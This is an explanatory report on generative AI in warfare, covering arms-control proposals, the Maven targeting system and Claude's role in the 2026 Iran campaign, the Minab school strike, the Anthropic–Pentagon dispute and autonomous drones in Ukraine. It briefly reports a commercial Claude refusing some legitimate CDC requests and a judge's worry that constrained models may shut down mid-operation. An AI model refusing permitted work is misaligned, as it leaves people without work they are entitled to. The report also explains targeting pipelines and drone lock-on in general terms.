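# Generative AI, future weapons and wars, and what great-power diplomacy can change

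## What is claimed, and the terms it uses

Armed forces have used computers to support decisions since the 1970s, and more recently they have trained software to recognise tanks, aircraft and people in pictures. Since 2023 they have taken up generative AI, which learns from large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or designs. They now use it, or study its use, for picking targets, attacking computers, designing weapons and planning for crises. The United States and China lead in the technology. Some statesmen and analysts argue that early choices by those two governments will affect which of the resulting weapons armies build and use.

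### Kinds of AI, and who decides

A large language model (language model for short) is a generative AI system that learns from text and can answer questions, write code and plan. An AI agent is a language model with tools and a goal, which takes many steps without a person directing each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that agents differ from earlier generative AI because they can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. For example, an agent can try to break into a network, whereas a chatbot can only describe how to do it.

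The AI that militaries already had is narrower. An image-recognition model labels a picture, for example as "tank" or "truck", usually with a score for how well the picture fits the label. It does not write or plan. Most such models are convolutional neural networks, programs that detect edges, then combine them into shapes and whole objects. *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI* (Araya and He, 2024) credits these networks with opening the way to much of today's military robotics and intelligence analysis. Language models came later. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, mentions a Pentagon trial of five commercial language models in July 2023.

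One product often contains both. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a data platform from the US company Palantir. The platform's vision models find and track vehicles, and its language interface lets an officer ask questions in plain English. Faults in these two parts need different fixes, so "AI chose the target" describes neither fault well. Wood and colleagues would drop the word "AI" from such debates as far as possible.

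MetaConstellation is a decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for a person to accept or reject. Early systems of this kind used decision trees that programmers wrote by hand, while current ones learn patterns from data. The person still decides, but on material that a machine has already sorted. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College study, argues that AI redistributes a staff's thinking across people and machines rather than simply making the old process faster.

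An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The degree of autonomy varies. Some drones steer themselves only over the last stretch, after the operator has lost the radio link, while other weapons would run a whole engagement alone or move as a swarm. Human control is the requirement that a person make, or be able to stop, a decision to use force, but states disagree on what satisfies this requirement. An officer who trusts machines too readily (psychologists call this automation bias) and approves a machine's list of targets in seconds meets a loose version of the requirement, but perhaps not a strict one.

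Arms control means agreed limits between states on having, testing, deploying or using weapons. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) include bans, caps on numbers and rules for use in war in the term, and point out that informal and even tacit understandings have sometimes held where treaties failed. A confidence-building measure is a weaker, voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Lamberth and Scharre suggest one for uncrewed ships, based on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

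### Four contests that AI may shift

How far AI changes war is unsettled. In the 2026 roundtable *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?*, Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek discussed its military uses. Lonergan warned against sweeping answers, arguing that AI is an enabler, like electricity, and that its effect depends on the organisations that adopt it. Asking about one kind of contest at a time is easier. Burdette, Heitzenrater and colleagues (2026) did this for RAND, a US research institute, in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, and call the result preliminary.

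Their first contest is between quantity and quality. Under Lanchester's square law, a formula for battles of attrition that dates from the First World War, a force's strength is the quality of one unit times the square of the number of units. In 1945 the German Me 262 jet was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51 propeller fighter, so three P-51s could have matched each jet, because three squared is nine. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the analysts' modern version, in which 300 autonomous fighters with the same nine-to-one edge lose to 950 cheap drones. The drones outnumber the fighters by 3.17 to one, and 3.17 squared is about 10, which is more than nine.

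AI could make the larger force the cheaper one as well. An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat, life support or flight training, and a robotic fighter might cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. However, the square law assumes that every aircraft can find and fire on every enemy, which seldom happens in real battles, so it probably overstates the advantage of having more aircraft.

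The RAND team thinks AI can help hiders as well as finders. It can combine satellite pictures, radar and radio intercepts faster than any analyst, which helps finders. But hiders could use it to direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and time troop movements to gaps in satellite coverage. Finders must also merge many sensors' reports into one picture, which is an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody knows a method that is sure to solve every large case quickly.

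The team expects the balance between central and dispersed command to stay close to what it is today. Headquarters and forward units each know things the other does not, and faster thinking at either end does not remove that gap. The team therefore expects mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and junior ones choose the means, to last.

The last contest is between cyber offence and defence. A defender has to protect millions of lines of code, while an attacker needs only one flaw in them. AI that writes cleaner code could reduce the number of flaws before release, which would help the defender most, although the AI tools would then become targets themselves.

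Only the first of these contests depends mainly on objects that an outsider could count. The other three depend heavily on software and on how forces organise themselves, which makes their results harder to limit by treaty.

### Where the claim comes from

By 16 November 2022, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, was calling AI the new frontier of arms control. Ignatius's *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* reports that he warned a forum in Washington of a "mad race for some catastrophe" if leading powers "don't find ways to limit AI's reach".

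On 13 October 2023 *Foreign Affairs* published *The Path to AI Arms Control*, a proposal by Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. Kissinger and Allison (2023) began with nuclear history. The United States and the Soviet Union found common interests even as they competed, and they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Later each had a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive a first attack and be used to retaliate, and neither could hope to win a nuclear war. In 1972 they limited missile defences so that neither would feel pressed to strike first. They also worked to keep the bomb from spreading to other states.

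Kissinger and Allison thought that Washington and Beijing could find similar common ground on AI, because only those two had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most advanced models. In their view, this gave the two countries a "narrow window of opportunity". In the 2026 roundtable with Lonergan and colleagues, Godek still placed the two countries well ahead of everyone else in algorithms, data and computing power.

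The article acknowledged that the nuclear comparison fails in three ways. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the bomb. AI deployment is hard to observe, unlike missiles, which inspectors can count. AI also moves too fast for negotiations that last decades, so restraint would have to come before states build it into their security. A year later Allison (2024), in *National Insecurity of AI*, still recommended nuclear history as the nearest precedent, while granting that nobody had confident answers about AI's risks.

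Kissinger and Allison asked for modest steps. They wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to talk privately, around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November, about how each judged the risks and what each was doing to prevent the most dangerous applications. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them. Formal negotiations and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would follow. Kissinger and Allison dismissed calls to pause or abolish AI development because, they argued, no great power had ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use against it. This argument weakens their own case more than they acknowledged. If it is right, talks may shape how states use military AI and may rule out a few forms of it, but they will not determine whether states have it.

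The stronger claim, about weapons themselves, appeared during the week of the summit. Researchers who study how AI might help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons made it in The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), a commentary published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's site on 16 November. They wrote that whatever happened in San Francisco could determine "the shape of conflicts to come, and the weapons used in them".

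In October 2022 Washington had imposed export controls, government rules that forbid or require a license for the sale of a technology abroad, on advanced chips for China. The researchers thought it unlikely that Washington could now ask Beijing to help build one system of restraint while enforcing another that targeted Beijing. Some US officials saw no such conflict because, according to The Japan Times (2023), they regarded the chip rules as arms control in their own right. The summit produced an agreement to hold talks on AI but did not limit any weapon.

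### Five premises and three rival views

For a meeting between two presidents to alter the weapons in a later war, five things have to be true.

1. AI changes weapons materially. If it only saves staff time, little hangs on the choice. Where people might use AI to make a weapon, researchers measure its uplift: how much better people do a harmful task with AI than with ordinary resources such as the internet.

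2. States can choose among these weapons. Banning all military AI would be like nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization", as Lamberth and Scharre put it, but governments did restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. They give up most readily what they need least. Chemical weapons are less terrible than nuclear ones and also less useful, and it is the chemical ones that states have banned.

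3. The major powers' choices depend on each other. China's armed forces treat AI as central to their modernisation, which aims to match or surpass the US military by mid-century, as RAND (2026) found from Chinese military publications. Restraint depends on the other side as well. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's breach of the laws of war almost always brought a breach by the other.

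4. Early choices are cheaper to make than late ones. A military that does not yet rely on a weapon loses less by renouncing it. On the other hand, governments know least at the start. In 1899 they banned expanding bullets in war, and police forces now use them widely because the bullets are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the general problem an "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench rules that do not work, and waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

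5. Compliance can be seen well enough. Verification is the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement, and it is hard for software, because a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one.

The case for urgency rests mostly on the fourth premise, whose historical support is weaker than it looks. Lamberth and Scharre list several bans that preceded widespread use, including those on blinding lasers, nuclear weapons on the seabed and military bases on the moon. Few armed forces badly wanted any of these. The bans may have held because they came early or because states gave up little by accepting them, and the list is not enough to tell which.

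Some analysts reject the claim because they think competition decides which weapons appear and talks follow. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), describes how US–Russian nuclear treaties broke down after wider relations did. Others hold that a lead, or the threat of retaliation, is safer than a deal. They can cite the US National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that America will win "only if it accelerates adoption" of military AI, a warning repeated in SCSP's *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024). A third group wants rules agreed by all states, not just two, because, as Araya and He stress, more and more countries will develop or buy such weapons.

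### Two games between states

Much of this disagreement is over what a government gains by building a weapon while its rival holds back. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to build one new weapon or hold back. In each pair of numbers, the first is how much A values the result and the second is how much B values it.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

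If A expects B to show restraint, A gets 4 from restraint and 3 from building. If A expects B to build, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from building. Each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Mutual restraint and mutual building are therefore both stable, because neither state gains by switching alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, and this game a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

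If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to A, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Here diplomacy selects the outcome without changing what either side wants. For example, a summit or a visible first step that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 on both sides can move each side's payoff from 2 to 4.

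Now let the state that builds alone receive 5.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Restraint is still worth 1 + 3*p*, but building is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Building is worth 1 more whatever A believes about B, so reassurance does not change A's choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and both states end with 2 although both would prefer 4. Restraint requires a change that brings the lone builder's payoff from 5 to below 4. A penalty of more than 1 would do this if the other side can detect the cheating, and so would a shared belief that the weapon endangers its owner. Either change restores a trust dilemma, in which the two governments still have to convince each other that they will show restraint.

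Theorists disagree about which game fits advanced AI. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, *U* = *m*ᵢ − *ψm*ⱼ with *ψ* above zero. A state that slows down for safety loses ground if its rival does not, so both cut safety to the minimum. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by contrast, argues that a race to artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is so dangerous, through war or loss of control, that each state would rather stop if the other did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes a similar view and assigns payoffs of 5 to each state if neither races, 3 to a state that races alone and 0 to its rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which game applies depends on whether the disadvantages of racing exceed the benefits of winning.

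The argument for a trust dilemma therefore depends on the technology being able to ruin the state that owns it. AI in nuclear command might qualify, since a false alarm there could kill the side that built the system. Software that helps an air force find more targets in a day is a much weaker candidate, because a state that alone has it gains much and risks comparatively little. Two governments may also judge the same weapon differently. If A believes it is in the first game but B values building alone at 5, B will build while A holds back, and A will get a payoff of 1.

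## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 air campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US part of the campaign. Officers chose them with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support system, which since late 2024 has included Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic. The weapons were largely familiar ones, such as the Tomahawk cruise missile, so the campaign is a fair case for studying what the software changed.

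### From sensor to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, one analyst in 2022 would have needed 85 years to look through a single day's images from the commercial satellite company Maxar. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took its place and built the current platform. The CSIS guide and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe a process with roughly six steps.

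1. The platform collects satellite and drone pictures, radar signals, intercepted communications and documents, and shows them on one map. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the pictures for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each one they find. An analyst can confirm or correct the label.
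3. Commanders ask for targets of a given kind, for example radar stations or missile batteries, and the software lists them and ranks them by importance.
4. A recommendation algorithm proposes aircraft or missiles that could attack a target, and the officer compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The officer picks an option and orders the strike.
6. Drones and satellites record the result. The software goes through the damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

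Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If they are right, a good part of the time saved comes from connected databases and a shared map, which don't require AI.

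### What Claude did and what older software did

The US military used computer vision to spot potential targets for years before it began using Claude. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the night in 2019 when US special forces raided the Syrian hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two farm labourers on their way home and blew off a third man's arm. On this account, the software was right that there was a vehicle, but people mistook it for a threat. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. According to Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said publicly in 2024 that computer vision had helped find targets for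 strikes, including some in Iraq.

Claude is reportedly used mostly to work with text. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. They can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. Palantir's tools let officers ask questions about documents they upload and build assistants for particular jobs.

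According to The Decoder's summary of a Washington Post report, Palantir's Maven system, which includes Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Guardian reported that the software also recommends weapons, taking into account stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Both reports describe the system as a whole and do not establish whether Claude itself chose any target or which of the six steps it carried out.

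The claims about speed are also poorly documented. An anonymous official at the geospatial agency credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. CSIS takes these figures from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and does not say how they were measured. The figures also don't cover accuracy. Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Air Force Times, show Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it gives no error rates. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had made strikes more accurate or less harmful to civilians.

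### Targets per day and minutes per target

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the White House. CSIS estimated that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks (cited in Pigman, 2026, *AI at war*). The table converts these numbers into the time available to check each target, assuming that 20 reviewers work round the clock and each target gets one reviewer.

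| | Targets a day | Average interval between targets | Time for each review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| After three weeks | 300 to 500 | 2.9 to 4.8 minutes | 58 to 96 minutes |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |

A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Twenty people working in parallel around the clock would have about 29 minutes for each target. If they work in two 12-hour shifts so that they can sleep, ten are on duty at any moment and each has about 14 minutes per target. If two people must check every target, each has about seven minutes.

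In an exercise in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. At 1,000 targets a day, 2,000 people would have 48 hours of staff time for each target. The staffing of the Iran campaign is not public, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that the degree of human oversight remains unclear.

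The assumption that officers reviewed each target on the day they struck it weakens this arithmetic more than the missing headcount does. Naval bases and factories do not move, so staff could have examined them months before the war. Preparing the first 1,000 targets over 100 days would have meant reviewing ten a day.

### Did AI set the pace?

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That implies an earlier ceiling of about 100 targets a day, a figure CSIS does not explain. In March 2003, 14 years before Project Maven began, US-led forces fired about 500 cruise missiles at Iraq on the opening day of their main air offensive. Several missiles may go to one target, but 100 still looks low. If 100 is the right baseline, the later pace in Iran was only three to five times as high.

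The rival explanation is that prepared target lists, aircraft and munitions set the pace. The daily total supports this, because it fell by half or more from its initial level of about 1,000. If the speed of the software had been the main limit, the total should have held steady or even risen as staff gained practice. A decline is what one would expect if planners had a long list ready on the first day and enough missiles and aircraft in place to work through it. Many targets, such as the 1,450 industrial targets in the White House's total, were also of a kind that planners can prepare early.

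According to RUSI, the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate before in its modern history, and AI seemingly made it possible. Maven may have contributed most after the first day, when staff had to assess damage and find new targets while the war went on. From the second day to the 38th, US forces still averaged about 324 targets a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

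Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes, but "supported" could mean that Maven found the target or only that it showed a known one on a map. Testing how much AI contributed would require a count of the targets that staff first nominated after 28 February, with and without AI. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Pigman on Maven's performance. On the public evidence, preparation explains the first day of strikes better than AI does, while AI probably let a smaller staff keep up the later pace.

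### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the attack, identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk and reports that three missiles hit the compound in rapid succession. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. At least 165 pupils, teachers and parents died. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a report carried by KEYT.

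The school stood on land that had once been part of a military base. By 11 March a preliminary US investigation had found that American forces were responsible. Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report cited by Futurism. The US military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

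Investigators sent their findings on the school strike to Central Command in April. An official said the later delay was due to a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings (Associated Press, 2026). Members of Congress demanded their release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

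AI's role is less clear. The investigation considered whether an AI model was to blame. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and called it human error. Former military officials and others who knew of the campaign told Semafor much the same (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Klare, however, writes that the school had been on "an AI-generated target list" that people did not supervise adequately. RUSI thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved in tracking or modelling the target or in choosing the weapon, but it infers this from the way US forces now work, not from any finding about Minab.

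The human-error account has the better support so far, though most of it comes from unnamed officials and the full findings are still secret. It also doesn't settle what part software played. A platform that combines databases will pass on an old mistake in one of them, and a faster process leaves less time for anybody to notice. But software might also have prevented the attack. Some targeting experts want every target automatically compared with public services such as Google Maps, so that a person would look again if the map showed a school at a supposed base.

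The Pentagon had lost about 90% of its programme for reducing civilian harm, former staff told ProPublica. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and the Pentagon restored only a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign. Meanwhile, the military was turning to AI, including Maven, for both targeting and reducing civilian harm, according to The Intercept (2026). Washington could have kept its civilian-harm staff without China's agreement, so some of the choices that affect how AI weapons are used are domestic.

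### Whether people really check

Admiral Cooper said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Human review is a weaker safeguard if reviewers trust machines too readily, a tendency called automation bias. They may accept a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. Reviewers may have made the second mistake at Minab if they saw the site on a screen with nothing to mark it as a school, but the published findings are too limited to show whether they did.

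In the best recent experiment on automation bias in a security setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, along with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew a great deal.

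This matters for Maven because its user base has grown quickly. Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years, which CSIS takes to mean about 80,000 people now. At that rate, half of all users have less than six months' experience with the system, and they may have learned enough to rely on it but not enough to doubt it. The experiment does not prove this, since its subjects were ordinary adults and no lives depended on their answers. Officers have training and legal advisers, but they also face pressure from superiors who are waiting for targets.

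Israel's war in Gaza provides evidence from real operations, though much of it comes from anonymous officers. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 described two systems, the Gospel, which proposed buildings to attack, and Lavender, which scored people by how closely their data resembled those of known militants. Lavender at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Neither system appears to have been generative AI. Officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although an internal check had found Lavender wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence.

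Twenty seconds is far less than the 29 minutes in the table above. Dividing hours by targets gives the maximum time reviewers could spend on each one, but doesn't measure how long they actually spend. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A rule requiring a person to approve each strike would address this concern only if it also specified how long the person has and what other information they must see.

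Much less is known about China. RUSI includes it among the countries whose militaries use AI in targeting, and RAND's reading of Chinese military publications, mentioned earlier, shows that AI is central to the military's plans. In 2025 researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system built on the Chinese language model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Their claim is about research software that has not been tested in war, and it does not show what the Chinese military has in service or how its officers would use it. American planners therefore have to guess how far ahead or behind they are, which makes it harder for them to justify slowing down.

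### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

By the time the bombing began, the Pentagon was trying to get rid of Anthropic, whose model, Claude, it was using. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Anthropic's terms for the military permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which means killing without a person's decision. They did not prohibit proposing targets for an officer to approve, as Maven does. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the military used Claude.

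In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called the concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

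Anthropic was threatened with designation as a supply chain risk to national security. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because using the act would imply that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation would label it a danger. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The war started the next day with Claude still in Maven, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets*.

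The Pentagon's supporters make a serious argument that an armed force cannot plan an operation around a tool if the supplier may object to a lawful use of it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a tool the military depends on. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular operation and would help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

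Hegseth made the designation under two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, and the courts have reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation during what it called "an active military conflict", as MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority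 that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

Katsas's worry has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the military uses a separate version, and any model trained to behave safely could refuse at a bad moment. That risk is a good reason for the Pentagon to test every model it buys, but a weaker one for singling out the one company that put its limits in a contract.

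The Washington ruling keeps Anthropic out of military contracts for now. In October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026) argued on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

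Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon has reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to provide AI on its classified networks, although CSIS could not say which of their models, if any, would go into Maven. A January memorandum from Hegseth requires an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. When Google withdrew from Maven in 2018, Palantir likewise took over the work, and Maven grew. A company that holds back alone loses the business to a competitor that supplies the capability, much as a state that holds back alone in the prisoner's dilemma puts itself at a disadvantage. Limits on military AI would last longer if they bound every supplier, which would take a law or a change of policy in Washington.

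## Drones that find their own targets in the Russia–Ukraine war

In the Iran campaign, AI was used at headquarters, and the strikes were mostly carried out with familiar missiles. In the Russia–Ukraine war, both armies are putting AI into the weapons themselves. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones account for more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). People still choose what most of these drones hit, but in July 2026 a Russian drone apparently selected its own target and killed three civilians.

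### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

The typical attack drone at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and costs about $500. Its camera sends live video to a pilot, who steers the drone into the target. The drone needs one radio link for the video and another for the pilot's commands, and a jammer can block either with radio noise.

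Jamming works best near the target. A radio signal's power falls with the square of distance, so if the pilot is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 m from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 400 (20²) times as strong as the pilot's. At 100 m it is 10,000 times as strong. Pilots can respond with stronger transmitters or unusual frequencies, but a drone that dives behind trees may lose its link anyway. The target also moves fastest across the pilot's screen in the last few hundred metres. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives both difficulties as reasons to automate the end of the flight.

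A drone that needs no link to a pilot can also be harder to detect, because many detectors work by picking up signals between the two. Three days before the fatal attack in the city of Zaporizhzhia, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia's new AI drones may evade early warning for this reason.

Armies can also get around jamming by controlling drones through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, as both sides have done since 2024. Jammers can't block the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But the cable is heavy, can snag and limits the range to tens of kilometres. Jamming makes autonomy attractive at the front, and autonomy matters even more for drones that fly hundreds of kilometres.

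### Remote piloting and locking on

Ukraine built its drone force on remote piloting. President Zelensky said in October 2024 that Ukrainian companies could make 4 million drones a year. Many drones missed their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak who flew FPV drones for Ukraine in late 2024 and early 2025, reported that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target, or 20% to 30% counting flights the team had to call off.

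The next level is lock-on, or terminal guidance. On current Ukrainian FPV drones it works like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen, usually a few hundred metres away.
2. The pilot marks the target, and the software draws a box around it.
3. A small onboard computer finds the same object in each new frame from the camera.
4. The computer steers the drone into the object, even if the radio link fails.

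The software only has to follow a patch of the picture, without identifying it as a tank. The pilot chooses the target but cannot call off the attack once the link is gone. Such a drone would comply with a rule that a person must choose each target, but not with a rule that a person must always be able to stop an attack.

Ukrainian companies sell lock-on as an add-on consisting of a compact chip, software and sometimes a camera. The TFL-1, from the company The Fourth Law, reportedly costs about $50, and more than 30 Ukrainian formations were using it by early 2026. The website Trench Art reports that large-scale use began on FPV drones in 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones in 2026, and that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay.

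Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who used to advise the Ukrainian government, wrote that drones with AI guidance often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine (summarised in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, 2025). At $500 a drone and $50 a guidance module, that would cut the cost of a successful attack from between $4,000 and $4,500 to between $550 and $1,100.

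The gain appears smaller in Jajcay's numbers. A 43% hit rate means about 2.3 drones per hit, and a rate of 20% to 30% means three to five. The two accounts may differ because some targets need several hits, or because Bondar's baseline is for places with heavy jamming. Lock-on probably saves many drones, but the fourfold to eightfold saving probably applies to bad conditions.

Russia also has drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep steering after they lose contact with the operator, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. They can navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera pictures with stored ones. Tomahawk missiles did this in the 1980s, but the equipment is now cheap and small, and engineers can move it from one aircraft to another.

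### Searching for a kind of target

At the third level, a person sends the drone to a place and the software decides what to hit there, which makes the drone a fully autonomous weapon. The best-documented example is a version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. On 6 July 2026, one hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators told the New York Times about it.

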